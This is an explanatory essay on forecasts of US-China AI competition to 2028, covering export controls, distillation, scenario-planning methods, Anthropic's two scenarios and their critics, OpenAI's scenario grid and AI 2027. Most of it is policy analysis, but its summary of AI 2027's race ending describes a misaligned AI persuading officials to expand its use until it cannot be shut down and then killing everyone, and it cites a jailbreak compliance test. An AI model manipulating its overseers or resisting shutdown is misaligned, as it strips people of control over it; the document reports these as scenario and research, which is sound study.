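# Forecasting US-China AI competition to 2028 with scenarios: lead, parity and stalemate

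## What is being forecast, and what do lead, parity and stalemate mean?

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence systems. Forty of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States, fifteen from China and three from Europe, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Since 2025, companies, research institutes and former officials have tried to forecast how the two countries will compare by about 2028. They disagree mostly about whether American models will be a year or two ahead, a few months ahead, or level. Some doubt that this gap is the right thing to forecast, since a country can be well ahead and still gain little power over its rival.

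The best-known attempt is *2028* (2026) by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It contrasts a future in which American models lead by 12 to 24 months with one in which Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it writes about and asks for policies that would hold them back, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Models, chips and copying

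A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. A model at the frontier in early 2025 would be unremarkable now. The public can't always use frontier models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised AI chips, that developers use to train and run models. Training a model takes a great deal of compute at once. Each answer from a trained model takes only a little, but this adds up when millions of people or thousands of automated agents are using it. With more compute, a developer can train a better model and run more copies of it. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%.

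A developer short of compute can make up some of the difference through distillation, which means sending a stronger model a very large number of questions and training its own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. The practice becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor that forbids it. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill its models.

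Drafting is a broader term than distillation, borrowed from cycling, where a rider saves effort by staying in another rider's slipstream. It covers distillation and everything else a follower gains from the leader's earlier work: published research, engineers who change employers, knowing that a method works before spending money on it, and the use of the leader's models as programming and research assistants.

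### The American chip controls

Export controls are the US and allied rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The main series began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department started requiring licences to sell China chips above a set level of processing power and data-transfer speed, or equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by making versions for China with the same processing power but a transfer speed just under the limit. In October 2023 the department extended the rules to cover those chips, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make some of the most important chipmaking tools, added their own limits in 2023. In December 2024 the department also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to an AI chip.

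After that, the policy changed direction several times. The outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to match in January 2026.

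The controls apply to the chip rather than its user, so a Chinese company that cannot import a given chip may still be able to rent time on it in a data centre in Southeast Asia. Anthropic cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models that way. "China's compute" can therefore mean chips made in China, chips located in China, or chips that Chinese companies can use, and each definition gives a different gap between the US and China.

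### What a scenario is

A scenario describes one possible future in detail, including its causes, usually without giving a probability. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written by British officials for the Government Office for Science, sets out five, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a take-off, and leaves their likelihood out of scope. The scenarios are meant for testing policies, by imagining a plan in each future and looking for where it would fail.

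A probabilistic forecast is a stated chance that a defined event happens by a given date. An invented example is "There is a 20% chance that, on 31 December 2028, no Chinese model scores as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best American model did a year earlier." The index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score for its ability. Readers can check at the end of 2028 whether the event happened, which they can't do with a scenario because it contains dozens of claims with no stated probabilities.

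Scenario planners and forecasters have tended to distrust each other. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes scenario planners as holding that there are too many possible futures to discuss anything but their plausibility, while forecasters believe that the odds can be calculated. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint paper by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman from the research organisation RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, points out that scenario planning gives no guidance on which future is likelier, and that a single forecasting question is so narrow that it is of little use alone.

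Two scenarios presented side by side without probabilities can look equally likely, even if their writers privately give one of them a 5% chance. A third outcome that they left out may be more likely than either.

### How people build them

The usual method starts with a list of things that matter a great deal to the outcome and that nobody can predict well. The planners pick two or three of these drivers, reduce each to a pair of opposite outcomes, cross them, and write out the story of each combination. For the US-China competition, one driver might be American chip policy. Another might be automated AI research, meaning AI systems doing the work of improving AI systems. Crossing the two gives four futures:

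| | US tightens chip controls | US loosens chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| **AI makes AI research several times faster by 2028** | The side with more chips runs more automated research, and its lead could widen quickly | Both sides speed up together, perhaps only months apart |
| **AI helps researchers but does not multiply their pace** | The American lead grows slowly as the difference in compute builds up | Chinese models stay close, and price and adoption decide more than quality |

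These cells are only illustrations, and a planner would argue over every one. The last step is to name signs that would show a reader in 2027 which cell the world is moving towards. Agachi and colleagues break each scenario into drivers, break the drivers into observable signals, and turn the signals into questions that forecasters can assign probabilities to. For chip policy, a signal might be the number of H200s that Washington licenses for China, and a question might be whether that number passes some threshold by a given month.

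The number of combinations grows quickly as drivers are added. The Government Office for Science based its original 2023 set on five drivers, which gives 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, crossed nine yes-or-no drivers, which gives 512 combinations, and cut them to roughly ten types. Deciding which combinations to cut takes most of the judgement. CFG, for example, discarded every future with an escalating arms race but no automated AI research, because it assumed governments would not race that hard without it. A reader who thinks they would will not find that future in the set.

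The choice of drivers also affects what scenarios are useful for. The British officials left out anything their own government might do, so that ministers could test policies against each future. Anthropic made American policy the driver, with a good future if the United States tightens the controls and a bad one if it does not. This design works well for making the case for a policy but less well for testing whether the policy would work, because the scenarios already assume its effect.

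### From nuclear war to oil

The scenario method grew out of American planning for nuclear war. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces its move into business through Herman Kahn, a defence strategist notorious for arguing that a country could survive a thermonuclear war. In a 1963 report, Kahn's Hudson Institute told the Pentagon how to construct "alternative future worlds" by listing political and military factors and varying them. By the end of the 1960s, Hudson was selling the approach to companies, and nearly a hundred of them, including IBM and Coca-Cola, sponsored its study of the future corporate environment.

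The oil company Shell made the method famous. Its planners began studying alternative futures in 1967 with Hudson's help, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*. Pierre Wack, who led much of the work, describes an early exercise in France in *Scenarios* (1985). It combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the French state would liberalise its oil market, to produce four futures. These were almost useless because managers could have guessed all four, and each pointed to a different obvious strategy.

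Shell's planners got further by asking what was already settled. They examined each oil-exporting country and found that none had both large reserves and a large need for the money. The countries able to pump far more oil therefore had little reason to do so, and supply was going to tighten whatever else happened. In 1972 the planners also wrote out a business-as-usual future and showed Shell's directors that it needed three separate miracles at once, one in exploration, one in the exporters' politics, and one in avoiding any war or accident. A good test of any scenario about 2028 is likewise to count the things that all have to go right.

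Shell's planners identified the cause of the disruption correctly, but they expected it around 1975 and it came in the autumn of 1973. That error of about two years is as long as the entire period these AI forecasts cover. Wack estimated that even within Shell, no more than a third of the critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios.

### Distance and effect

The capability gap is the number of months since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best. For example, if the first American model as good as the best Chinese model of June 2028 appeared in March 2027, the gap in June 2028 is 15 months.

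A gap of 12 months or more is a long lead, and one of about 3 to 12 months is a short lead. Parity is a gap under about 3 months in either direction, small enough for a single new release to change who is ahead. These cut-offs are conventions, but CFG also uses a one-year threshold. It calls an American lead narrow if it is under a year, and a developer a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

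The gap measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which can differ a lot from the time the follower needs to catch up. Suppose the follower gains one point a month on some test, while the leader has gained two points a month for the past 15 months. If the follower now stands where the leader stood 15 months ago, the gap is 15 months. But the leader is 30 points ahead, so the follower will take 30 months to reach the leader's present level. The two numbers are equal only if the follower can make the same gains as quickly as the leader did. Anthropic uses both measures. In its good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 with the lead still growing, and China doesn't have comparable models until 2029 or 2030.

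Dominance means that one side can turn its AI position into lasting power over the other, and stalemate means that neither side can, whatever the capability gap.

In the 15-month example, China's models in June 2028 are as good as America's were in March 2027. If those models are good enough to protect China's important networks and threaten American ones, and the United States still cannot destroy China's nuclear forces before they launch, the United States has a long lead but is in a stalemate. If the newest American models instead made it possible to find and disable every Chinese missile, the United States would have dominance with the same 15-month gap. Parity does not guarantee stalemate either, because a two-month advantage could be enough for dominance if it produced a weapon that worked at once and could not be countered.

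CFG's method also separates a lead from dominance. It treats the size of the American lead as one of nine drivers, and "decisive strategic advantage", which it defines as AI able to undermine nuclear deterrence, as a result of other developments. That is an extreme form of dominance, and milder ones are possible, such as control over the technology that other countries' economies run on.

### Why 2028

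Several developers expect very powerful systems by 2028. Anthropic expects "transformative AI", by which it means something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such expectations help these companies raise money, but they also reflect a trend in what models can do. The research group METR measures the length of software tasks that the best models complete about half the time, based on how long the tasks take people. The Government Office for Science puts METR's figures at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold rise in just under two years. The same growth again would bring the figure to about 2,100 hours, roughly a working year, in early 2028.

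The trend covers only software tasks, at a success rate few employers would accept, and its pace may change. Segal reported in 2026 that many leaders of frontier labs think superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field) is possible in three to five years if current methods keep scaling, but that other researchers are more sceptical. Even the optimistic range starts in 2029, so a forecast for 2028 assumes that systems well short of superintelligence will already affect the balance of power between states.

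Chips are the other reason. The chips that will train models in 2028 have to come from factories that mostly exist already, using designs that engineers are finishing now. Nvidia and Huawei announce their product plans years in advance, and the comparison of the two that Anthropic relies on gives figures for 2026 and 2027. Wack called this kind of knowledge "predetermined elements" and gave the example of the monsoon: once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, anyone can say which towns downstream will flood and on what day. Forecasters can estimate with some confidence how many advanced chips the world will make until about 2028, but after that they are guessing about factories that nobody has ordered. It is much harder to predict who will be allowed to buy the chips. The US government changed its policy on this at least three times between April 2025 and January 2026.

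## What do Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 claim?

Anthropic published its paper on 14 May 2026, while Donald Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip licences and access to cloud computing. The timing was no coincidence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already claimed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek made chip controls more important than before. Later that year, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Anthropic's head of national security policy described three races with China: to the frontier, for distribution abroad and for adoption. The 2026 paper adds political resilience to these, and includes two scenarios and a set of policies.

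### Why Anthropic wants a long lead

Anthropic starts from the belief that whoever builds the most capable AI systems first will shape the rules for everyone else. Authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and Anthropic thinks AI could remove that limit. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance.

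Anthropic also expects military effects to come quickly. A government with a new capability in targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms could deploy it "in weeks, not years". Its example is its own model, Mythos Preview, which helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure.

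The remaining reason is safety. Anthropic thinks developers in a close race will release models sooner and test them less, and that governments will hesitate to regulate. It cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. It also cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak (phrasing meant to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, but they aren't evidence that a close race is the cause or that American labs would take more care with a longer lead.

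### Four fronts

Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest on four fronts. These are intelligence (who builds the most capable models), domestic adoption (who uses AI most effectively in business and government), global distribution (whose chips, data centres and models the rest of the world runs on) and resilience (who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy).

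Anthropic ranks intelligence highest, partly because better models win more customers. But it accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. It doesn't say how large a deficit China could make up this way. If fast adoption can outweigh a four-month gap, perhaps it can outweigh a twelve-month one. Anthropic discusses resilience only in a short paragraph, and neither scenario describes how either country copes with job losses or unrest.

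### The two futures

In Anthropic's good scenario, Washington has closed the loopholes in its export controls, Chinese labs have much more trouble getting computing power through smugglers and overseas data centres, and Chinese chipmakers are still years behind. American models lead by 12 to 24 months and the gap is growing, so China matches the best models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. The world economy relies on American AI, while Chinese AI companies find customers only in a small group of autocracies. American defenders use their better models to keep Chinese hackers out of their networks. The lead also attracts allies, who bring customers and agree on common rules, which strengthens the lead further. Beijing then has more reason to bargain over AI safety and trade.

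In the bad future, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Washington has loosened its controls, and Chinese labs have gone on distilling American models and renting American chips overseas. They also use American models to speed up their own research. China gets more out of its slightly weaker models because the government has pushed them into the economy and the army faster. Chinese hackers have gained access to more critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, offering second-tier but cheap models. These data centres use older Chinese chips, which China can spare because American chips meet part of its demand at home. Beijing gains influence over the countries that depend on them. In the introduction, Anthropic warns that China might overtake the United States, but this doesn't happen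 in the scenario.

Anthropic thinks which scenario happens depends on three US policies. The first is to stop chip smuggling, limit Chinese use of overseas data centres and tighten the rules on chipmaking tools, including their maintenance. The second is to make clear in law that distilling a company's models without permission is illegal, punish those who do it and help American labs share information about it. The third is to promote exports of American AI. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Anthropic expects the policies to reinforce each other, since a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively.

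### The argument in steps

The argument has nine steps. Below, "measured" means someone has counted the thing, "inferred" means the claim is a conclusion drawn from such counts, and "assumed" means Anthropic offers little or nothing that could settle the claim.

1. AI able to transform economies and armies will exist by 2028. This is assumed. Capabilities are rising fast, but the date is a guess.
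2. The countries with the best models will set the rules, and armies will field new capabilities within weeks. This is assumed too.
3. Compute matters more than any other input. Anthropic infers this from more than a decade in which models improved with compute. It goes further when it calls talent, data and better algorithms "irrelevant" without enough compute.
4. The United States and its allies have far more compute than China, and the difference is growing. The present difference is measured and its growth is projected from companies' product plans.
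5. Chinese models are nevertheless only several months behind. This is measured, with an uncertainty that Anthropic admits.
6. Chinese labs have stayed that close by getting round the chip controls and by exploiting American models. This is inferred. Both things happen: prosecutors have charged three people, one of them a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But it doesn't estimate how many months of progress either route is worth.
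7. American policy can close both routes. This is assumed.
8. Once they are closed, the lead will grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028. This is assumed, and the paper contains no calculation behind the range.
9. A lead of that length gives democracies a durable advantage, and a lead of a few months does not. This is assumed.

The scenarios depend heavily on the claim about compute. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate in December 2025 that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", so if compute mattered less than Anthropic thinks, little would hold China back. The May paper adds that Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute.

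The weakest step in the argument is the claim that closing the two routes would gain a year or more. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supplied one of the missing numbers in December 2026. It estimates that Chinese models are about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The larger gap would just reach the bottom of Anthropic's range, but some drafting, such as reading published research, would continue under all three policies.

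### What the pair leaves out

Anthropic gives neither future a probability. It says in its summary that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible", while the scenario presents the lead as the result of acting. A member of Congress weighing the cost of tighter controls therefore can't tell whether Anthropic thinks they would work nine times in ten or one time in three.

Anthropic also gives no scenario between an American lead of a few months and one of one to two years, although the actual lead was in that range when the paper came out. Anthropic put it at "at least several months". In November 2026, Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to the paraphrase in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The simplest forecast for 2028 is that the American lead stays roughly as it is, at half a year or a little more.

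Because only American policy drives the outcome, neither scenario covers a future in which Washington tightens the controls but China stays close because its engineers find more efficient methods or its chipmakers do better than expected. The scenarios also leave out a future in which Washington does little but American labs pull away because AI is doing more of their research.

In the months after publication, the Trump administration kept its controls on the most advanced chips but remained open to selling China the H200. It took no tougher steps against smuggling through Southeast Asia and did not sanction companies for distillation, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September. That is close to the inaction Anthropic warned about, yet the American lead was still six or seven months in December. This is weak evidence, since half a year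 is too short for most effects of chip policy to show. Events also differed from Anthropic's bad scenario, in which China buys American chips under licence. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

In the good scenario, China falls behind and does little else. NDTV describes China's possible retaliation as the main difficulty for Washington, because China can restrict the rare earths that go into missiles and drones. Anthropic's scenarios don't mention rare earths. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay published in The Cairo Review a year before Anthropic's paper, suggests that Beijing might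 move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not, if it believed that American companies were close to human-level AI using chips made there. This is speculation, but a planner would want a scenario about a commanding lead to include it.

Shell's planners counted how many things had to go right at once in a comfortable future. Anthropic's good future needs a willing Congress and administration, effective enforcement in several other countries, cooperation from the allies that make chipmaking tools, some way to stop distillation, continued failure by Chinese chipmakers, and no Chinese retaliation that makes Washington back down. The bad future needs fewer changes because most of its causes were already present in May 2026, though it also requires China to be better than the United States at adopting AI.

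Neither scenario includes a stalemate. Anthropic calls an overwhelming American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression" and doesn't consider that a nuclear-armed China might be as hard to coerce as before even if the United States were 18 months ahead.

In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should deliberately slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. This gives democracies another reason to want a lead, because they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Amodei's answer was "as large as possible". Anthropic gives a specific range of 12 to 24 months in the May paper but never explains why 12 months would be enough and 9 would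 not.

### Do the controls push China to innovate?

Critics have long argued that export controls backfire. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December 2026 that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China, where Huang has put the AI market at $50 billion.

Anthropic responds to this objection by accepting that Chinese labs innovate but arguing that their improvements don't make up for the shortage of compute. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute, so labs with more compute find more improvements. The effect should get stronger as AI models do more of the research. On chips, Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before the controls, and sees little evidence that China will catch up.

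The reply about algorithms is reasonable but incomplete. Anthropic's main complaint is that American discoveries reach Chinese labs within months, and a lead in compute can become a lasting lead in algorithms only if that stops. This part of the reply therefore depends on the success of the policies it is supposed to support.

Huang even denies that China is short of compute. In an April interview reported in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's Huang Says Mythos Shows Need for US-China AI Dialogue*, he said that training Mythos took a "fairly mundane" amount of compute that is "abundantly available in China". Executives at Chinese labs disagree. Anthropic cites several who name the chip shortage as a chief constraint, and one at a large cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". These statements deserve some weight because they give Washington a reason to keep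 the controls, which the executives presumably don't want.

In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai takes a more careful position than either side. Cai says pressure may force Chinese progress, but the effect "is not automatic". Cai expects higher costs first, then a push to replace foreign technology, and a jump in capability only after a long process, if at all. If so, Anthropic could be right about 2028 and Huang about the 2030s. Which date matters more depends on how soon AI changes the balance of power.

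### Jeffrey Ding's charge of dogma

That question is central to the most detailed criticism of the paper, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which Jeffrey Ding published in ChinAI about two weeks later. Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies affect the rise of great powers. He grew up in evangelical churches and compares Anthropic to one, citing its unquestioned beliefs, claims to special insight and unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. He lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded.

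The most serious objection, if Ding is right, is about speed. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that all of them took a long time to spread. Electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Ding expects AI to need the same slow reorganisation and cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to redesign their jobs around directing and checking the AI. A whole army or economy would have far more to reorganise. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead in 2028 matters little, and the long-run disadvantage of pushing China to build its own chips matters more.

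A reader commented under the essay that Ding was dismissing the possibility that AI might soon start improving itself. Events since May support the reader's view and make Ding's joke that human-level AI is "always two years away from being two years away" less convincing. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems.

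Ding's history has held up better, since writing code inside an AI company is very different from reorganising a navy's supply system. The speed of adoption probably differs by field. A small team of hackers or security engineers can use a better model the week it arrives, as Firefox's developers did, so Anthropic's "weeks" is plausible for cyber operations. But Ding reads the Firefox work as a sign that many of its systems were already fairly hard to attack. For drones, Ding notes that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where development cycles have shrunk to weeks. Anthropic offers no evidence that armies adopt new technology this quickly outside such cases.

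Ding also disputes that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, an assumption on which Anthropic's bad scenario depends. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and Ding's forthcoming research finds that China uses shared military and civilian technology less efficiently than the United States does. If China were a few months behind on models, it might then be behind on using them too, leaving nothing to shift the balance of power in its favour. Anthropic could answer that cloud computing is a poor guide to AI, which the Chinese government is pushing much harder, but it doesn't compare Chinese and American adoption rates.

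Ding also rejects the choice between a democratic and an authoritarian AI system, because the two are already mixed. For example, the American search company Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. On safety, Ding doubts that a large American lead would necessarily produce better outcomes and points out that tighter chip controls will make it harder to get the cooperation with China that Anthropic says it wants. Ding accepts that the controls may still be worthwhile but thinks Anthropic should have mentioned this drawback.

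### A company that gains from its own advice

The Chinese response focused on Anthropic's motives. Six days after the paper came out, the state-run Science and Technology Daily published *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026). A longer article in the same newspaper, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, accused Anthropic of belittling Chinese labs to look superior, using Washington to hold back its competitors, and seeking government help with sales abroad. Its evidence is mostly about prices. Anthropic's models reportedly cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. The writers expressly set aside the merits of the proposals. Anthropic's paper also argues from motive when it dismisses Chinese officials who call the controls futile as probably trying to influence American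 policymakers.

Almost everyone in the dispute has a motive, so motives can't settle who is right. Cai observes that positions in Silicon Valley mostly follow business models. Nvidia wants to sell chips and favours looser export controls, Anthropic sells access to closed models and favours strict ones, and Meta, which has favoured releasing its models openly, argues against banning Chinese models. But financial ties don't explain every position. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about China, although Nvidia is one of Anthropic's main suppliers and is investing $10 billion in it.

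The complaint is stronger against particular proposals, especially a law against distillation. A reader commenting on an essay on the subject by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that Anthropic's terms of service forbid everyone, including American academics and makers of open models, to distill its models for a competing product. The reader sees the national security argument as cover for getting Congress to back a clause that Anthropic wanted anyway. A law aimed only at foreign labs would avoid most of this problem. Anthropic asked for "a legislative clarification that distillation attacks are illegal", and how broadly that applied would depend on how Congress defined an attack.

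A company that calls for government action can also become its target. On 12 June 2026, four weeks after Anthropic's paper, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees, and the company had to switch the models off for all its customers. Yao Xu and Guo Borui conclude in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that a company relying on state power may become subject to it. The order is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives in May, since the company had not asked for such a measure.

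Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks those who look for a hidden motive miss how sincere people like Amodei are. When Zhang explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese conference-goer who has worked around AI for years, the man asked, "Then … nothing else?" But sincerity doesn't reassure Chinese researchers. Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely shared post in September that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that a world in which Anthropic controlled it was the outcome to prevent. In Anthropic's good scenario, a few American labs lead the world, which Anthropic expects to make cooperation with China on safety easier. But Zhang finds that the Chinese researchers closest to the American AI community, on whom much of that cooperation would depend, are starting to conclude that only anti-Chinese ideology drives Anthropic.

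## What other futures have forecasters drawn?

Anthropic's scenarios have two outcomes, and US policy determines which one occurs. Other forecasters have varied other factors, and Anthropic's method could not have produced some of their futures, such as one in which China wins with weaker models or one in which a war ends AI development. Four sets of scenarios, published between April 2025 and January 2026, show how much the futures depend on which factors forecasters choose to vary.

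### Compute and adoption

Around the start of 2026, OpenAI's Intelligence & Investigations team published four futures for the following two years. *AI Global Scenario-Planning* (2026), signed by Sam Brannen, varies how much compute the United States has relative to China and how widely the world uses American AI. The grid below follows the layout in DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*:

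| | US compute growth slows | US compute pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **US leads in adoption** | *The US Standard*: China adds compute, but its models lag, and other countries trust American companies more | *America's AI Century*: the US gets past its shortages of power and permits and opens a commanding lead |
| **China leads in adoption** | *Global AI with Chinese Characteristics*: looser export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and a weak American economy put China ahead in models, chips and use | *China's AI+ World*: the US keeps building, but Chinese AI is cheaper and easier to customise, and more countries choose it |

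The United States wins both futures in the top row and loses both in the bottom row, so the winner depends on adoption, not compute. Anthropic, by contrast, ranks the quality of models first. The US Standard also fits poorly with the view that compute determines how good a country's models are, since China has plenty of new compute in that future and still lags.

OpenAI doesn't estimate the gap in months. Model quality appears only as an outcome in its scenarios, and in China's AI+ World OpenAI doesn't say which side has the better models. The scenarios therefore can't be used to estimate how far China will trail the US in 2028, but they may be more useful for judging whose AI Indonesia or Brazil will be using.

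OpenAI has a commercial interest in the choice of drivers. It needs enormous data centres, and it called for more American investment in AI infrastructure in its newsletter *The Prompt* a few weeks before the scenarios appeared there. In the scenarios, removing infrastructure bottlenecks is one of the two things that lead to the best American future. The bottlenecks are real, but a company with spare data centres might have chosen a different driver.

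The team named three signs to watch: Chinese progress on compute, market shares in each region, and how fast the two countries adopt AI at home. It assessed them in a mid-January follow-up, which NetEase's *OpenAI 内部报告* ("OpenAI internal report") reprints with a commentary. The team blamed a shortage of compute for Chinese labs' training delays, outages and late releases. Meanwhile, Chinese open models had risen from 1.2% of weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, to nearly 30% at their peak in 2025. By April 2026, four of the six most used models there were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

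With America ahead on compute and China gaining users, this looks most like China's AI+ World. But OpenRouter is a poor sample of worldwide use because it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. According to the NetEase commentary, more than half the use of open models on OpenRouter was role-playing, while Anthropic's Claude models had over 60% of the programming work. China may be winning the cheap end of the market by volume, but little of the expensive end.

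OpenAI gave no probabilities. A blogger who reposted the text from a Chinese point of view gave 40% to China's AI+ World, 25% to America's AI Century, 20% to Global AI with Chinese Characteristics and 15% to The US Standard. The blogger gives no method, and the figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes outside the grid, such as an even split of the market or a war over Taiwan.

### Two endings, with China months behind

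*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is a scenario meant as a prediction, which most scenario planners refuse to make. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Published on 3 April 2025, it follows an imaginary American company called OpenBrain as its AI systems take over AI research. The writers said that their goal was "predictive accuracy", and they gave dates and quantities wherever they could because they find most claims about the future frustratingly vague.

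The story branches once, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than the ones they tried to give it. The evidence is speculative, and China is only months behind. In the race ending, which TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025) summarises, the company carries on at full speed and the government uses the system throughout the armed forces and the civil service. The system persuades officials to use it ever more widely, until nobody is likely to shut it down. It then organises a huge build-up of robot factories and eventually kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain accepts outside oversight and builds a system that its leaders and senior officials can control, and the United States strikes a favourable deal with China's weaker, misaligned system.

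America is ahead in both endings, so the size of its lead does not separate the good future from the bad one. Its size matters because it affects the people deciding whether to slow down. If China is three to six months behind, a six-month slowdown would use up the whole lead.

Many readers thought the AI Futures Project had underrated China. Its reply, *Why America Wins*, mostly compares shares of advanced AI chips. The group expected the United States to keep about 75% of the world's total through 2027, and China about 15%. That five-to-one advantage seems to imply a much longer lead than three to six months. But no single American company has close to 75%. Google had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%.

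In the story, Beijing starts pooling its chips in 2026 until a single national project has 10% of the world's compute. The leading American company grows to 15 or 20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. China narrows the gap further by stealing algorithms and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The group calls its assumptions conservative. It assumed that the US would keep enforcing the chip controls badly, that China would pool nearly everything and that American companies would pool almost nothing. If China pooled only 5% of the world's compute, the leading American project would have three or four times as much.

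The AI Futures Project argues, against a common objection that China has far more engineers, that an advantage of two to four times would make little difference. In its model of automated research, a developer with a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best people alive, but no more compute, would progress only 25 times faster, because the researchers would have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

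This is less decisive than it sounds. If every doubling of researchers gave the same proportional benefit, and a thousandfold increase gave 25 times the speed, then twice the researchers would give about 1.4 times the speed and four times would give about 1.9. Those gains aren't negligible next to a compute advantage of 1.5 to 2 times. The group has two better replies. America recruits from the whole world, so China may have no advantage in researchers, and good ideas leak quickly in both directions, which makes it hard for either country to keep a lead in algorithms.

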